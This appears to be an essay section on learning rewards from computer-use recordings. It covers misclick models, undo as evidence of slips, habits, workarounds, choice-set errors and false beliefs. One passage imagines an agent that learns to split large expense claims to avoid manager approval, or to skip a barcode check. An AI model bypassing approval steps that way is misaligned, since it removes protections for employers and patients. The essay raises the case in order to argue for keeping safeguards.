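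P(miss) = 1 − erf( (2.066/√2) · (W/A) · (2^((T − a)/b) − 1) )

Here T is the time she actually took, and erf is the error function, used to calculate areas under the normal curve. The constant 2.066 sets the miss rate at about 4 per cent when she moves at the predicted speed.

They tested the formula on 16 people, who made 28,800 clicks in time with a metronome set to between 40 and 130 per cent of each person's predicted movement time. On average, the predictions were within 3.6 percentage points of the measured error rates. The overall error rate of 21 per cent doesn't show how often people misclick in ordinary work, because the metronome forced them to hurry. In an earlier phase without the metronome, participants aimed for a 4 per cent error rate and missed 4.4 per cent of the time.

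Target size affected the miss rate more than the formula predicts. People missed 12 per cent of targets 64 pixels wide, 21 per cent at 32 pixels and 31 per cent at 16 pixels. Increasing the distance from 192 to 512 pixels raised the miss rate only from 20 to 24 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

Suppose "Add expense" in the office worker's menu is 25 pixels high and she starts 200 pixels above it. With the average constants from the metronome test, the formula gives a predicted time of 628 milliseconds. If she takes that long, she misses on 4 per cent of attempts. If she takes 20 per cent longer, she misses on about 0.2 per cent, and if she takes 20 per cent less, she misses on about 19 per cent.

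The same normal distribution also predicts where her misses land. Half of them overshoot, so when she hurries she hits "Add note", directly below, about 9 per cent of the time. She hits the item two places below less than 0.01 per cent of the time. If the designers had put "Delete claim" directly below "Add expense", she would hit it as often as she now hits "Add note", unless she slowed down.

People may well slow down near a dangerous button, which the formula can account for because it uses the time they took. If few people hit "Delete" by mistake and everyone moved slowly near it, they were probably taking care. If they moved at full speed and the button was far from everything else, its position explains the low error rate. A learner that has only the final clicks can't distinguish these cases.

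The formula needs the start and end points of each movement, their times, and the size of the target, which the accessibility tree can supply. Few pipelines were designed for this use, but the formula doesn't require the full cursor path that CUA-Suite keeps.

### Inferring the target of a tap

On a touchscreen, the problem is worse because a fingertip is wide. Bi and Zhai (2013), in *Bayesian Touch*, treat each tap as uncertain evidence of the intended target. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person meant target t, given a tap at point x, is proportional to

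P(x | t) · P(t)

P(t) is the probability, before the tap, that the person wants t. Taps for a given target follow a normal distribution around its centre, and its variance has two parts:

σ² = αW² + σₐ²

The first part grows with the size of the target, because people aim less carefully at large targets. Its α is a constant, unrelated to reliability. The second part is the imprecision of the finger itself, which Bi and Zhai consider negligible for a mouse cursor. They measured both parts with 18 people tapping circles on a phone. The vertical variance was 0.0108 times the squared diameter plus 1.33, in square millimetres, so even for a tiny target, taps have a vertical standard deviation of more than a millimetre.

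They then tested the Bayesian rule on 18 other people, who had to tap a circle closely surrounded by others. Under the usual phone rule, which selects a target only if the tap lands inside its visible edge, 19.6 per cent of taps failed. The Bayesian rule reduced this to 5.9 per cent, although it treated every circle as equally likely to be the target before each tap.

Most of the gain came from taps that landed in the gaps between circles. A simple rule that assigned those taps to the circle with the nearest centre had an error rate of 6.3 per cent. Taps that land on the wrong circle are harder to assign correctly, and they matter most for reward learning because a tap on empty space usually does nothing.

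The prior P(t) can help with these harder cases. Suppose two 5-millimetre circles sit one above the other, half a millimetre apart. A person aiming at the lower circle is about 13 times as likely to tap half a millimetre inside its edge, on the side facing the upper circle, as a person aiming at the upper one. If the task makes the upper circle more than 13 times as likely to be the target beforehand, a tap there was probably a slip. For a tap in the centre of the lower circle, the prior odds in favour of the upper circle would have to be nearly 13,000 to one.

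In a reward learner, the Boltzmann model can supply this prior. The person first chooses a target t according to its value, and her hand then lands at x:

P(x | s) = Σₜ P_Boltzmann(t | s) · P(x | t)

This replaces the mixture's general noise term with one that depends on what the person was aiming at. It combines two lines of research, and none of the papers discussed here tests the combination. However, each part has good evidence, and most of the extra information it needs is already on the screen.

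### A worked example: Save or Delete

Suppose a person has finished editing a claim, and "Save" is next to "Delete". The numbers in this example are invented. From the rest of the recording, the learner estimates a probability of 0.95 that she means to save and 0.05 that she means to delete. She clicks "Delete", which happens with probability 0.03 if she meant to save and 0.97 if she meant to delete.

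P(meant Save | click on Delete) = (0.95 × 0.03) / (0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97) = 0.0285 / 0.077 ≈ 0.37

So the click alone suggests she probably meant to delete, but leaves a lot of doubt. She then presses Ctrl+Z. Suppose people undo 80 per cent of their slips and only 2 per cent of their intended deletions.

P(meant Save | click, then undo) = (0.0285 × 0.8) / (0.0285 × 0.8 + 0.0485 × 0.02) ≈ 0.96

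| What the learner sees | Probability that she meant "Save" |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95% |
| Click on "Delete" | 37% |
| Then an undo | 96% |
| Or no undo, though one was available | 11% |

The learner can keep both explanations, counting the step as 0.96 of a choice to save and 0.04 of a choice to delete. Filtering out the step would lose the evidence that the demonstrator meant to save.

The answer depends heavily on how often people undo actions they intended. If the user is new to the program and tries buttons to see what they do, she might undo 30 per cent of her intended deletions. The undo then raises the probability that she meant to click "Save" only to 61 per cent.

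### How reliable is an undo?

The best direct study of undo as a sign of trouble comes from usability research. In *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*, Akers, Simpson and colleagues (2009) had 35 people build a bridge or a room in SketchUp, a 3D modelling program. Participants could press a button to report a problem. Afterwards, they watched short video clips of the moments around each undo, erasure and report, and explained to a partner what had happened.

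Undo and erase together revealed 74 of the 95 problems the study found, including 23 of the 25 severe ones. Of the 324 episodes clear enough to analyse, 64 involved no problem. Undo produced none of these false alarms. Erasing produced 63, often because people were removing temporary guide lines, and the other came from someone who pressed the report button by accident.

Results from everyday recordings would probably be worse. Akers and colleagues gave people fixed goals because otherwise many undos would have reflected a change of mind. They also counted any usability problem, including a misunderstanding of how a tool works. Someone who resizes a rectangle, sees it distort and undoes the change has not made a slip, because she performed the action she intended. One participant pressed undo after an action that had done nothing, just to make sure.

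The study also suggests that asking people to flag their own misclicks would miss many of them. In 30 of 52 explanations for not reporting a problem that an undo or erasure revealed, participants said they blamed themselves and not the software. A later study, Akers et al. (2012), added aborted operations to the list of signals, which on an ordinary screen might mean pressing Escape or closing a dialog straight away.

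Hospitals have gone further in checking what a quick reversal means. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested a rule that searches order logs for cases where a clinician places an order, promptly cancels it and then places it for a different patient. The standard version of the rule allows ten minutes for each step. Researchers phoned clinicians soon afterwards to ask whether the first order had been an error. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports that more than 76 per cent of flagged events were wrong-patient orders.

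A cancellation without a matching new order is harder to interpret. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) analysed 21.4 million orders from one year at a large health system in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. Clinicians cancelled 1.8 per cent of the orders within 30 minutes. About a third of the cancelled orders soon reappeared with a detail changed or for another patient. The rest included both errors and ordinary changes of plan. Spector and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 66 per cent of medication orders cancelled within 45 minutes were errors, and say the share falls considerably for orders cancelled after 30 minutes.

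The same reasoning applies to clicks, on a scale of seconds. If the office worker opens a note, undoes it and clicks the item directly above, she almost certainly missed. If she opens a menu, looks at it for five seconds, closes it and goes to a different part of the program, she was probably exploring. If she deletes a claim and restores it after reading an email, she probably changed her mind. She meant to do what she did in the last two cases, so a learner that treats every undo as a slip will misclassify them.

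Even a strong signal produces many false alarms when slips are rare. With the undo rates from the worked example and slips on 4 per cent of clicks, only about 63 per cent of undos would follow a slip. A filter that removed every undone action would remove about three deliberate actions for every five slips. Developers could measure the real rates as the hospitals did, by asking annotators about an undo soon after it happens.

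### Slips that leave no trace

All of these signals depend on the person noticing the error. Spector and colleagues describe their measures as capturing near misses, errors that clinicians caught before they reached the patient. A clinician who never notices that she has the wrong chart open doesn't cancel anything, so her order looks like any other.

Suppose "Sales" is next to "Training" in the list of cost centres, and the office worker clicks "Sales" by accident and doesn't notice. The recording would be the same as the one she made by misreading the email. The learner can infer very little from the missing undo, because people can't undo slips they haven't noticed. In the "Save" example, the missing undo lowered the probability of a slip to 11 per cent only because people were assumed to notice and undo most of their slips.

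Other people's recordings of the same choice would usually outweigh a misclick. When a screen appears only once in the data, the learner has to rely on the pointing model and any information about the goal in the instruction.

Some slips are obvious to the person but impossible to reverse. If "Delete" is permanent, she can't undo it, so the probability that she meant "Save" stays at 37 per cent. Many programs ask for confirmation before a permanent action, and the answer is evidence of what she intended. If people confirm 98 per cent of the deletions they intended and only 10 per cent of those they didn't, a click on "Yes" lowers the probability of a slip to 6 per cent. But people who see such dialogs every day often click "Yes" without reading. If they confirm 70 per cent of accidental deletions, the probability falls only to 30 per cent.

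A person can also repair a slip outside the recording. If she clicks "Send" instead of "Save draft", she may phone the recipient to apologise, and the recording will end with an email that she seems to have sent on purpose.

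## How should it treat a habit or a workaround?

A habit lacks the signs that help a learner recognise a misclick. The office worker doesn't undo her spreadsheet export or hesitate over it, and she will do it again next month. If her colleagues ran into the same crash, or learned the routine from her, their recordings will show the same export. A learner that looks for consistent behaviour will therefore mistake the export for a preference, much as a match reward favours the most common route.

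More recordings help with scattered slips, but they don't solve this problem, because each further export raises the learner's confidence in the same wrong conclusion. Hong and colleagues proved a limit on reward error that doesn't depend on the number of recordings. To do better, the learner needs to account for why people keep using slow methods, which researchers in human-computer interaction have studied since the 1980s.

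### Experienced people who keep slow methods

John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson called the problem the "paradox of the active user" in 1987. People at work want to get the task done, so they don't stop to learn methods that would save them time later, and they apply what they know from older tools to new software.

Bhavnani and John (2000), in *The Strategic Use of Complex Computer Systems*, describe a man in an architectural office who had used a drafting program for more than two years. He had to remove the ceiling-panel lines that crossed 21 air vents on a drawing. He cut the lines one by one and then trimmed each cut end to the edge of its vent, which took about half an hour. The program had a "fence" command that could select everything inside a vent for deletion in one step, and he had used it on other tasks. A model of the task, based on the methods of Card, Moran and Newell, predicted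 that the fence would have cut his time by 71 per cent.

His slow method also produced slips. In a stretch covering three vents, he spent 16 per cent of his time making and correcting errors, and left one wrong line in the drawing without noticing. Removing the slips from that recording would still leave the habit that caused many of them.

Nine other experienced users in the office behaved similarly, and Bhavnani and John estimate that these users could have saved between 40 and 75 per cent of their time. In an earlier study they cite, an experienced user repeated a drawing task after a short talk with an expert and finished in 67.5 per cent less time. Some of that gain may have come from doing the same task twice.

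Spreadsheet users show the same pattern. Bhavnani and John describe a study of business students who had used Lotus 1-2-3 for 16 months. One task was to set five columns to one width and a sixth to another. The quick way is to set all the columns at once and then change the sixth, but only 2 of 14 students did so. The other 12 set every column separately.

Bhavnani and John considered several reasons why people didn't use the faster methods. They doubt that people are indifferent to speed, since an architect in the office told them that anything that saved time was valuable. They also doubt that the faster methods take more mental effort, at least in tasks this simple. They think it more likely that people never learned the methods, or that older routines were too strong. Only 2 of the 26 drafting manuals they examined went beyond describing commands for simple tasks. People also can't see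 from a printed drawing that they used a slow method, because it looks just as clean.

The man with the air vents had spent years drawing on paper, where erasing all the unwanted lines before redrawing saves switching between eraser and pencil. He seems to have kept this routine in a program where it no longer helped much.

Tak, Westendorp and van Rooij (2013), in *Satisficing and the Use of Keyboard Shortcuts*, found that people seldom used shortcuts and that lack of knowledge did not fully explain why. Even under time pressure, people often did not choose the method they themselves believed was fastest. Tak and colleagues explain this as satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Lane, Napier and colleagues (2005), in *Hidden Costs of Graphical User Interfaces*, had earlier described the same failure to move from menus and toolbars to shortcuts.

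This complicates inverse reinforcement learning, because a standard learner assumes that a person who knows two methods and picks the slower one benefits somehow from that choice. In the experiments by Tak and colleagues, people picked the slower method while believing that the other was faster.

In 2004, Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray studied people who had practised one system for 20 or 40 hours and people who had used another for two years. The inefficient methods that people preferred tended to work in many situations, and each step produced a visible result that prompted the next. The office worker's export fits this description because a spreadsheet can add up figures from any program, and she can see every stage of the work on the screen.

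### A routine that outlasted its obstacle

Gray and Veksler (2005), in *The Acquisition and Asymmetric Transfer of Interactive Routines*, describe an experiment that closely resembles the history of her export. They asked 32 students to program a simulated DVD recorder. The controls for a show's start time were on one row and those for its end time were on the row below, with separate columns for hours, tens of minutes and minutes. People normally work along the rows, setting the whole start time and then the whole end time.

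Gray and Veksler made half the students press a button above a column before setting anything in it, and release that button before using another column. At first, this added about 12.5 seconds each time they programmed a show. The students responded by working down the columns, setting the start hour and the end hour together, then the tens of minutes for both times, and so on. This is an odd way to enter a time, but it takes fewer button presses.

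After four shows, some students changed to the other version of the recorder. Those who gained the column buttons started working down the columns almost at once, but those who lost them kept setting times column by column, although nothing now prevented them from doing it the usual way.

So fixing an obstacle may not change people's behaviour, even when they have followed the routine for less than an hour. But with practice, the students who kept the odd routine had become as fast as those who had worked along the rows throughout, so they had little reason to change. The experiment therefore does not show that people will keep an inefficient workaround. The evidence for inefficient habits comes from the drafting office and the studies of shortcuts.

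The column-by-column routine can mislead a reward learner, even though it is harmless. Someone who saw only the last four shows might conclude that the students cared about keeping start and end times in step.

### Four reasons for the same export

Suppose a learner has a year of the office worker's recordings, and she exports her expenses every month. At least four explanations fit.

| Why she exports | What the reward should pay for | What would support this explanation |
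|---|---|---|
| She wants a spreadsheet | An editable file with correct totals | She edits, saves or sends the file, and goes on exporting after trying the report |
| She doesn't know about the report | Correct totals by any route | She switches soon after someone shows her the report |
| She knows the report fails | Correct totals by any route that works | She exports only where a report has crashed, and switches when she hears of the repair |
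| She acts from habit | Correct totals by any route | She agrees that the report is quicker, then drifts back to exporting |

Three of the four explanations imply almost the same reward, so a learner that can't distinguish ignorance from habit may still train a good agent. The serious mistake is confusing a user who wants the file with one who wants only the totals.

The built-in report's crash is a fact about the software, so the learner should record it in its model of what happens after a click. If the learner records it in the reward, as a dislike of built-in reports, the agent will keep avoiding the report after someone has fixed it.

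Repairing the report without telling the worker reveals very little about why she exports. She will carry on exporting if she wants a file, has never heard of the report, or has stopped thinking about it. Even if she avoids the report because it crashes, she won't change until someone tells her that it works.

Her response can still be misread. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that all four explanations start at 25 per cent. A colleague tells her about the repaired report, and a month later she is still exporting. The probability of this is 95 per cent if she wants a file, 60 per cent if she acts from habit and 20 per cent under each of the other two explanations. The learner then checks what happened to the spreadsheet and finds that she closed it without saving, which has a probability of 5 per cent if she wanted the file and 70 per cent otherwise.

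| Explanation | At the start | She goes on exporting | She also discards the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a spreadsheet | 25% | 49% | 6% |
| Doesn't know about the report | 25% | 10% | 19% |
| Knows the report fails | 25% | 10% | 19% |
| Habit | 25% | 31% | 56% |

If we knew only that she keeps taking the detour, the most likely explanation would be that she wants the file. But the recordings also show her discarding it, so that is no longer the most likely explanation. What people do with the result of a detour is therefore often better evidence of what they want than how often they take it. This evidence also has limits. A saved file wouldn't prove that she wanted it, because she might save every file out of habit or keep copies in case of an audit.

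Comparing groups of employees could help where nobody can run a test. If employees who joined after the repair use the report while longer-serving colleagues export, the old crash probably explains the export. If the new employees export too, they may need the file, or their longer-serving colleagues may have taught them the routine. Bhavnani and John warn that when everyone in an office misunderstands a program in the same way, even passing work to one another doesn't expose the misunderstanding.

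### What the person could have chosen

If she doesn't know about the report, it is outside her choice set, which is the term Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* for the options a person was really choosing among. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

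In the Boltzmann formula, the choice set is the list of actions in the denominator, so it affects what the learner infers from every click. Suppose β is 2 and the learner starts with even odds that the office worker wants an editable file or only the totals. If she wants the file, exporting is worth 2 points more than the report. If she wants only the totals, the report is worth 1 point more because it is quicker.

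If she knows both options, she exports 98 per cent of the time when she wants the file and 12 per cent of the time when she wants totals. One export then raises the probability that she wants the file to 89 per cent, and ten exports raise the odds to more than a billion to one. If she doesn't know about the report, she exports in either case because it is her only option, so her exports provide no evidence of which she wants.

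If the learner starts with a 50 per cent probability that she has never heard of the report, one export raises the probability that she wants the file to 64 per cent, and ten raise it only to 65 per cent. Ten exports are hardly more informative than one because a person who doesn't know about the report on Monday probably doesn't know about it on Tuesday. A learner whose model gave her a new chance of noticing the report each time would wrongly treat the ten exports as independent evidence.

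Some errors about the choice set do more harm than others. Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing small grids containing lava and gave the learner a wrong list of the routes the person could have demonstrated. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward this learner earned than one with the right list. Each row averages 24 cases.

| Learner's list of options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
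|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

When the person could have chosen the best option, the learner did slightly better on average if its list of her options included some outside her choice set. She picked the best option, so the learner correctly inferred that it was better than the extra ones, even though she never compared them. When the best option was missing from her choice set, the learner treated her failure to choose it as a rejection.

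The worst results came when the learner's list included a best option that the person didn't have and left out some that she did. Suppose the office worker doesn't know about the report, and exports because the only alternative she knows is adding up the figures by hand. The learner's list includes the report but not adding by hand. Exporting is then the slowest option on the list, so the learner infers that she likes to spend time on her expenses. In one simulated case of this type, regret reached 24.7.

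The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors about the list didn't change what the agent did. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a generous list, since this makes the worst combination less likely. That protects reasonably well against extreme cases, but it doesn't help with options the worker has never heard of, and a developer who lists every menu command in a program will include many of those.

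They also prove that errors about the choice set cancel out on average if lists that are too long and too short are equally likely and the person would have made the same choice from either list. An employee who needs the file meets the second condition, because she would export it whether or not she knew about the report, but an employee who would switch to the report after learning about it does not.

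The simulated choice sets were mostly random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In one further test they gave the simulated person a plausible bias, so that she considered only routes that ended at the square labelled "goal", although a route that stayed away from it would have avoided the lava. The learner assumed that she had considered and rejected the safer route, and the regret was 0.67.

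### Modelling a habit as one choice

Habit is a different problem, because the person knows about the other option and may even prefer it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A for four days. Given that her only goal is to reach the office, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each morning's choice as independent of earlier ones.

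Laidlaw and Dragan instead suppose that a person chooses a whole policy, with probability

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. Each observed action then makes some policies more probable and others less. After four days of route A, most of the probability is on policies that take route A, so the model predicts route A again.

The number of possible policies is enormous, so they trained a neural network to turn short lists of random numbers into policies that score well but differ from one another. A separate setting controls how consistent each policy is, meaning how much a person's earlier actions reveal about her later ones.

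The test used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The models had to predict each player's next action in three kitchens. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of them. The new model did nearly as well as a behaviour-cloned model trained on other people's games, although it learned about each player only from that player's current game, which lasted less than three minutes. In some situations players repeated the same inefficient action every time, and the new model adjusted to this while the Boltzmann model kept predicting the efficient action.

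These results are strong evidence that people's inefficiencies persist from one moment to the next. They don't show that the model can recover what people want, because it already had the true reward. Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work, but they point out that a human model that can't explain behaviour under the known reward will also struggle to infer an unknown one.

To simplify the expense example, suppose the office worker has only two policies, to export every time or to use the report every time, and the learner sees ten months of exports. The first export reveals her policy, so the other nine add nothing. Modeling her choice this way could correct the overconfidence that comes from treating the exports as ten separate decisions.

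However, the strength of that first piece of evidence depends heavily on β, because J adds up the points lost to the habit over all ten months. If the report is worth 1 point more each time, the habit loses 10 points in total. With β at 2, the model makes the habit e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times less likely than using the report, so the learner still infers that she must want the file. With β at 0.2, the probability that she wants the file is 89 per cent, the same as after a single export in the standard model.

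A developer therefore can't apply a β that suits single clicks to policies. The calibration phase that Ghosal and colleagues propose could help if it lasted long enough for people to form habits. The model also assumes that people are usually close to the best policy. Laidlaw and Dragan found this assumption accurate enough in Overcooked, but it might hold less well in an office where people could do their work in half the time.

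A well-calibrated version keeps the learner from becoming overconfident, but the learner still can't distinguish between the explanations using exports alone. It needs other evidence, such as the discarded file.

### When the detour avoids a safeguard

Workarounds in hospitals can be dangerous, whereas the explanations so far all treat the longer route as harmless. Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose, so that the system can check that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues studied such systems at five hospitals by shadowing nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings and analysing logs of overridden alerts.

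They found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Some nurses attached patients' barcodes to carts, door frames or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others scanned medicines for several patients in advance and carried them on one cart. The causes included smudged or torn barcodes on medicines, wristbands that patients had soaked or chewed, failing batteries, unreliable wireless connections and emergencies. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2 per cent of patients and 10.3 per cent of medicines charted.

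Those percentages don't measure harm. If a barcode is unreadable and the nurse has checked the label by eye, overriding the alert may be the right thing to do. The possible consequences Koppel and colleagues identified include giving the wrong medicine, the wrong dose or a dose at the wrong time.

When a patient's wristband is ruined, scanning a barcode on the door frame is a sensible response, since the patient needs the medicine and the scanner requires a barcode. It also defeats the check, because the door frame barcode scans the same way whoever is in the bed. The system's log would show an ordinary successful scan.

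A reward based on the completed record would give this action the maximum score. If the door frame is closer than the bed, a reward that also favours speed would score it above scanning the wristband. The four explanations don't cover this case either. A learner could correctly infer that the nurse wants to give the right medicine to the right patient, and that scanning the door frame is only a means to that end, without detecting that it removes the protection the wristband scan provides.

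A workaround can bypass a safeguard in office software. Suppose claims above 500 euros need a manager's approval, which takes three weeks, and an employee splits a 600-euro claim into two of 300. She may be owed the money and need it for rent. But an agent that learned only to get claims paid quickly would split every large claim it handled, including any that a manager would have refused.

The learner needs information about what a skipped step was for. A step that produces nothing the user wants can still protect her, a patient or her employer. In a recording, a wait for approval looks just like wasted time, so a method that removes detours will remove it too.

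### Finding workarounds in event logs

Process mining can help find possible workarounds. It reconstructs how work actually flows through an organisation from event logs, which list who did what to which case and when. An analyst can then compare this with the prescribed procedure and find cases where someone skipped an approval, reversed two steps or did a colleague's job.

Outmazgin and Soffer (2013), in *Business Process Workarounds*, examined which kinds of workaround process mining can detect. They took six types that occur in practice and looked for them in five real processes. They could detect four, but the other two left no usable traces in the event logs. They count only intentional departures from procedure as workarounds, and point out that ordinary compliance checking doesn't separate these from accidental ones.

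Screen recordings could show some of what logs miss. An expense system's log would show that the office worker exported her claim lines and never opened the report. A recording would also show her adding up the columns and closing the spreadsheet without saving. If the recordings went back far enough, they might include the crash that led her to start exporting. A first export within minutes of an error message would be good evidence of a workaround, and a hundred later exports without an error message would suggest that it had become a habit.

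Process mining needs a procedure to compare the behaviour with. An employer has rules for approving claims, but AgentNet's annotators had no prescribed way to do most tasks. Without a procedure, software can detect that a route is long or unusual, but not that it departs from a prescribed one. If everyone uses a workaround, software can't detect it as unusual either.

The comparison also shows where the departure occurred, but not why. An analyst still has to find out whether the employee who skipped an approval was dealing with an emergency, avoiding a delay or hiding something.

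### Should the agent adopt it, drop it or report it?

Organisations face a similar choice when they find staff using a workaround. The title of Beerepoot and van de Weerd's (2018) paper lists the options for hospitals: *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*. An agent can't usually redesign the software, but it can adopt the workaround, drop it, or tell somebody about the problem.

The best argument for adopting a workaround is that the worker may know something the learner doesn't. The built-in report might leave out refunds, and she may have learned this from an earlier mistake. The workaround may also include a check that the recording doesn't show. She reads the lines in her spreadsheet as she adds them up, and sometimes notices a hotel bill entered twice. An agent that uses the built-in report will produce the table sooner but miss the duplicate.

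The argument for dropping a habit or workaround is that many exist because of constraints an agent doesn't have. Gray and Veksler's students rearranged a whole task to avoid a few button presses. People also avoid shortcuts they would have to memorise and reports that once wasted their afternoon. An agent doesn't need months of practice to use an unfamiliar command, and it can wait to see whether the report fails before exporting the data. Each extra screen also takes an agent time and computation and adds another chance of error, so a 20-step export may be worse for an agent than for a person who can do it without thinking.

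This is a good reason to keep the person's effort out of the reward. If the learner infers that columns of figures are pleasant and reports are unpleasant, the agent will behave as if it shared the person's constraint.

Some constraints apply to both the worker and the agent. If the report still crashes, it will crash for the agent too, which then has as much reason to export as the worker does. Approval rules also bind an agent acting on the worker's behalf. In other cases the agent has less to rely on than the person. A nurse who scans a barcode on the door frame may recognise the patient's face and know which medicine he takes. An agent that sent the same record would remove the barcode check and have nothing to replace it.

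Reporting makes most sense when the workaround avoids a safeguard or a fault that somebody could fix. An agent handling the 600-euro claim should submit it whole, and it could tell the worker that approval will take three weeks and ask whether she needs an advance. If the report crashes, the agent can export the lines and tell whoever maintains the program about the crash. Developers should consider who receives such messages, because employees who learn that an agent tells managers about their shortcuts will have good reason to hide them, making the recordings less representative of how they work. The agent can tell the maintainer that the report crashed twice this morning without naming any employee.

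Asking is often easier than inferring. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for choices that seem unlikely given the options, then ask the person what she could have chosen. An agent could ask the office worker whether her manager needs the spreadsheet or only the totals. It would learn more from one answer than from another year of exports, provided she had looked at the report recently enough to know what it can do.

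When nobody can ask, a sensible default is to reward the result and let the agent choose how to reach it, as long as it keeps any step that might be a safeguard. This default will sometimes be wrong. The manager may not get the editable file he wanted, and some approval steps will remain that no longer protect anybody. Both errors are fairly easy to fix, because the manager can ask for the file and the company can remove the step. The default keeps possible safeguards because a payment that should have gone to a manager first is harder to undo.

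## How should it treat a person who pursued the wrong goal or acted on a false belief?

Rewarding the result works only if the learner can identify the right result to reward. When the office worker charged the Lisbon trip to sales, she got the result she intended, so a reward inferred from her success would train an agent to repeat her error.

### Three goals that can come apart

A learner could aim at any of three goals. The written instruction is the request as somebody worded it. The pursued goal is what the person was trying to do when she clicked. The informed goal is what she would endorse if she knew the relevant facts, such as what the email asks for and what the trip was for.

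The written instruction and the informed goal agree in the original story, but small changes to the story make them differ. Her clicks are the same in every row of this table.

| What happened | Written instruction | Pursued goal | Informed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| She skims a correct email | Training | Sales | Training |
| She skims an email in which the sender named the wrong cost centre | Training | Sales | Research |
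| She skims a correct email, then writes the task description for the recording herself | Sales | Sales | Training |
| The sender phones to say that sales should pay after all | Training | Sales | Sales |

The worker's behaviour reveals the pursued goal best, but that goal is wrong to reward in the first three rows, as is the written instruction in the last three. The informed goal is right by definition, but nobody can observe it. A learner that is too confident about what people would endorse will overrule the worker in the last row, where she was right.

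A sensible learner therefore needs all three. It can explain her clicks by the goal she pursued and treat the written instruction as strong but fallible evidence of the informed goal, which the reward should follow. If she and the sender would still disagree after learning all the facts, better inference can't settle the conflict between them.

### Inferring what a person believed

A false belief can explain an action that would otherwise look like an odd preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers preferences and beliefs together. In simplified form, their model of a person is

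P(a) ∝ exp(α · Σₛ p(s) · EU(s, a))

Here p(s) is the probability the person assigns to state s of the world, EU(s, a) is the expected value of action a in that state, and α plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann formula. The person chooses fairly well given her beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. The model also allows for temptation by dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so a nearby reward can temporarily outweigh a better one further off.

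In one example, a person takes a roundabout route through a small town, passes a closed noodle shop, and eats at a vegetarian café. If he thought the noodle shop was open, he probably wanted noodles and settled for the café. If he knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of how much he likes noodles, and he may have gone the long way to avoid passing a doughnut shop. The learner keeps both explanations and gives each a probability.

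Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain either this route or another one. For each route, the model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched the participants', with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, participants saw someone choose a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that he preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 participants thought he did. The participants' figure has a margin of 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split, but it shows that many people don't equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. All these tests compared the model only with onlookers' judgements and couldn't check it against the walker's real preferences, because he was imaginary.

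The same approach can explain the charge to sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner starts with an 85 per cent probability that the worker understood the email, 10 per cent that she mistook the trip for a client visit, and 5 per cent that she wanted to protect the training budget and would charge sales whatever the email said. If she understood the email, she would charge sales only 1 per cent of the time, by a misclick, but under either of the other explanations she would charge sales 98 per cent of the time. After seeing the charge, the learner assigns a probability of 63 per cent to the false belief, 32 per cent to the wish to protect the training budget and 5 per cent to the misclick.

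The text people type can reveal what they believed, provided they were being honest. Expense forms, for example, often have a box for the purpose of the trip. If she types "client visit" there, a misclick becomes very unlikely. But someone who was deliberately moving the cost might type the same words to hide it. If such a person would type them half the time, and a person with the false belief would type them 70 per cent of the time, the probability of the false belief rises only to 74 per cent.

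### A mistaken picture of the software

Some false beliefs are about the software. Suppose a clerk thinks that "Archive" deletes messages, and archives every piece of junk mail. A learner that models the button correctly will infer that he wants to keep junk mail.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer this kind of belief. They assume that a person follows the Boltzmann formula, but with values based on the person's own picture of what each action does, called the internal dynamics. The learner first watches the person do tasks whose rewards it already knows, and finds the internal dynamics that best explain the actions. It then keeps those dynamics fixed and infers the reward in new tasks.

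The training tasks have to vary. If the learner sees only one task, it can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Several tasks rule out this explanation because the person's belief would have to change from one task to the next.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward learning on simulated people who moved around a grid of 49 squares but had the direction buttons mixed up, for example pressing "left" when that button moved them down. Standard IRL, which assumed that they knew what the buttons did, failed to learn useful rewards, while the two-stage method learned accurate ones. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

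Reddy and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions were best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then built an assistant that worked out where each player's action would have taken the craft in the slower game, and chose the action that would bring it closest to that result in the real game. Players landed successfully far more often with this help. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

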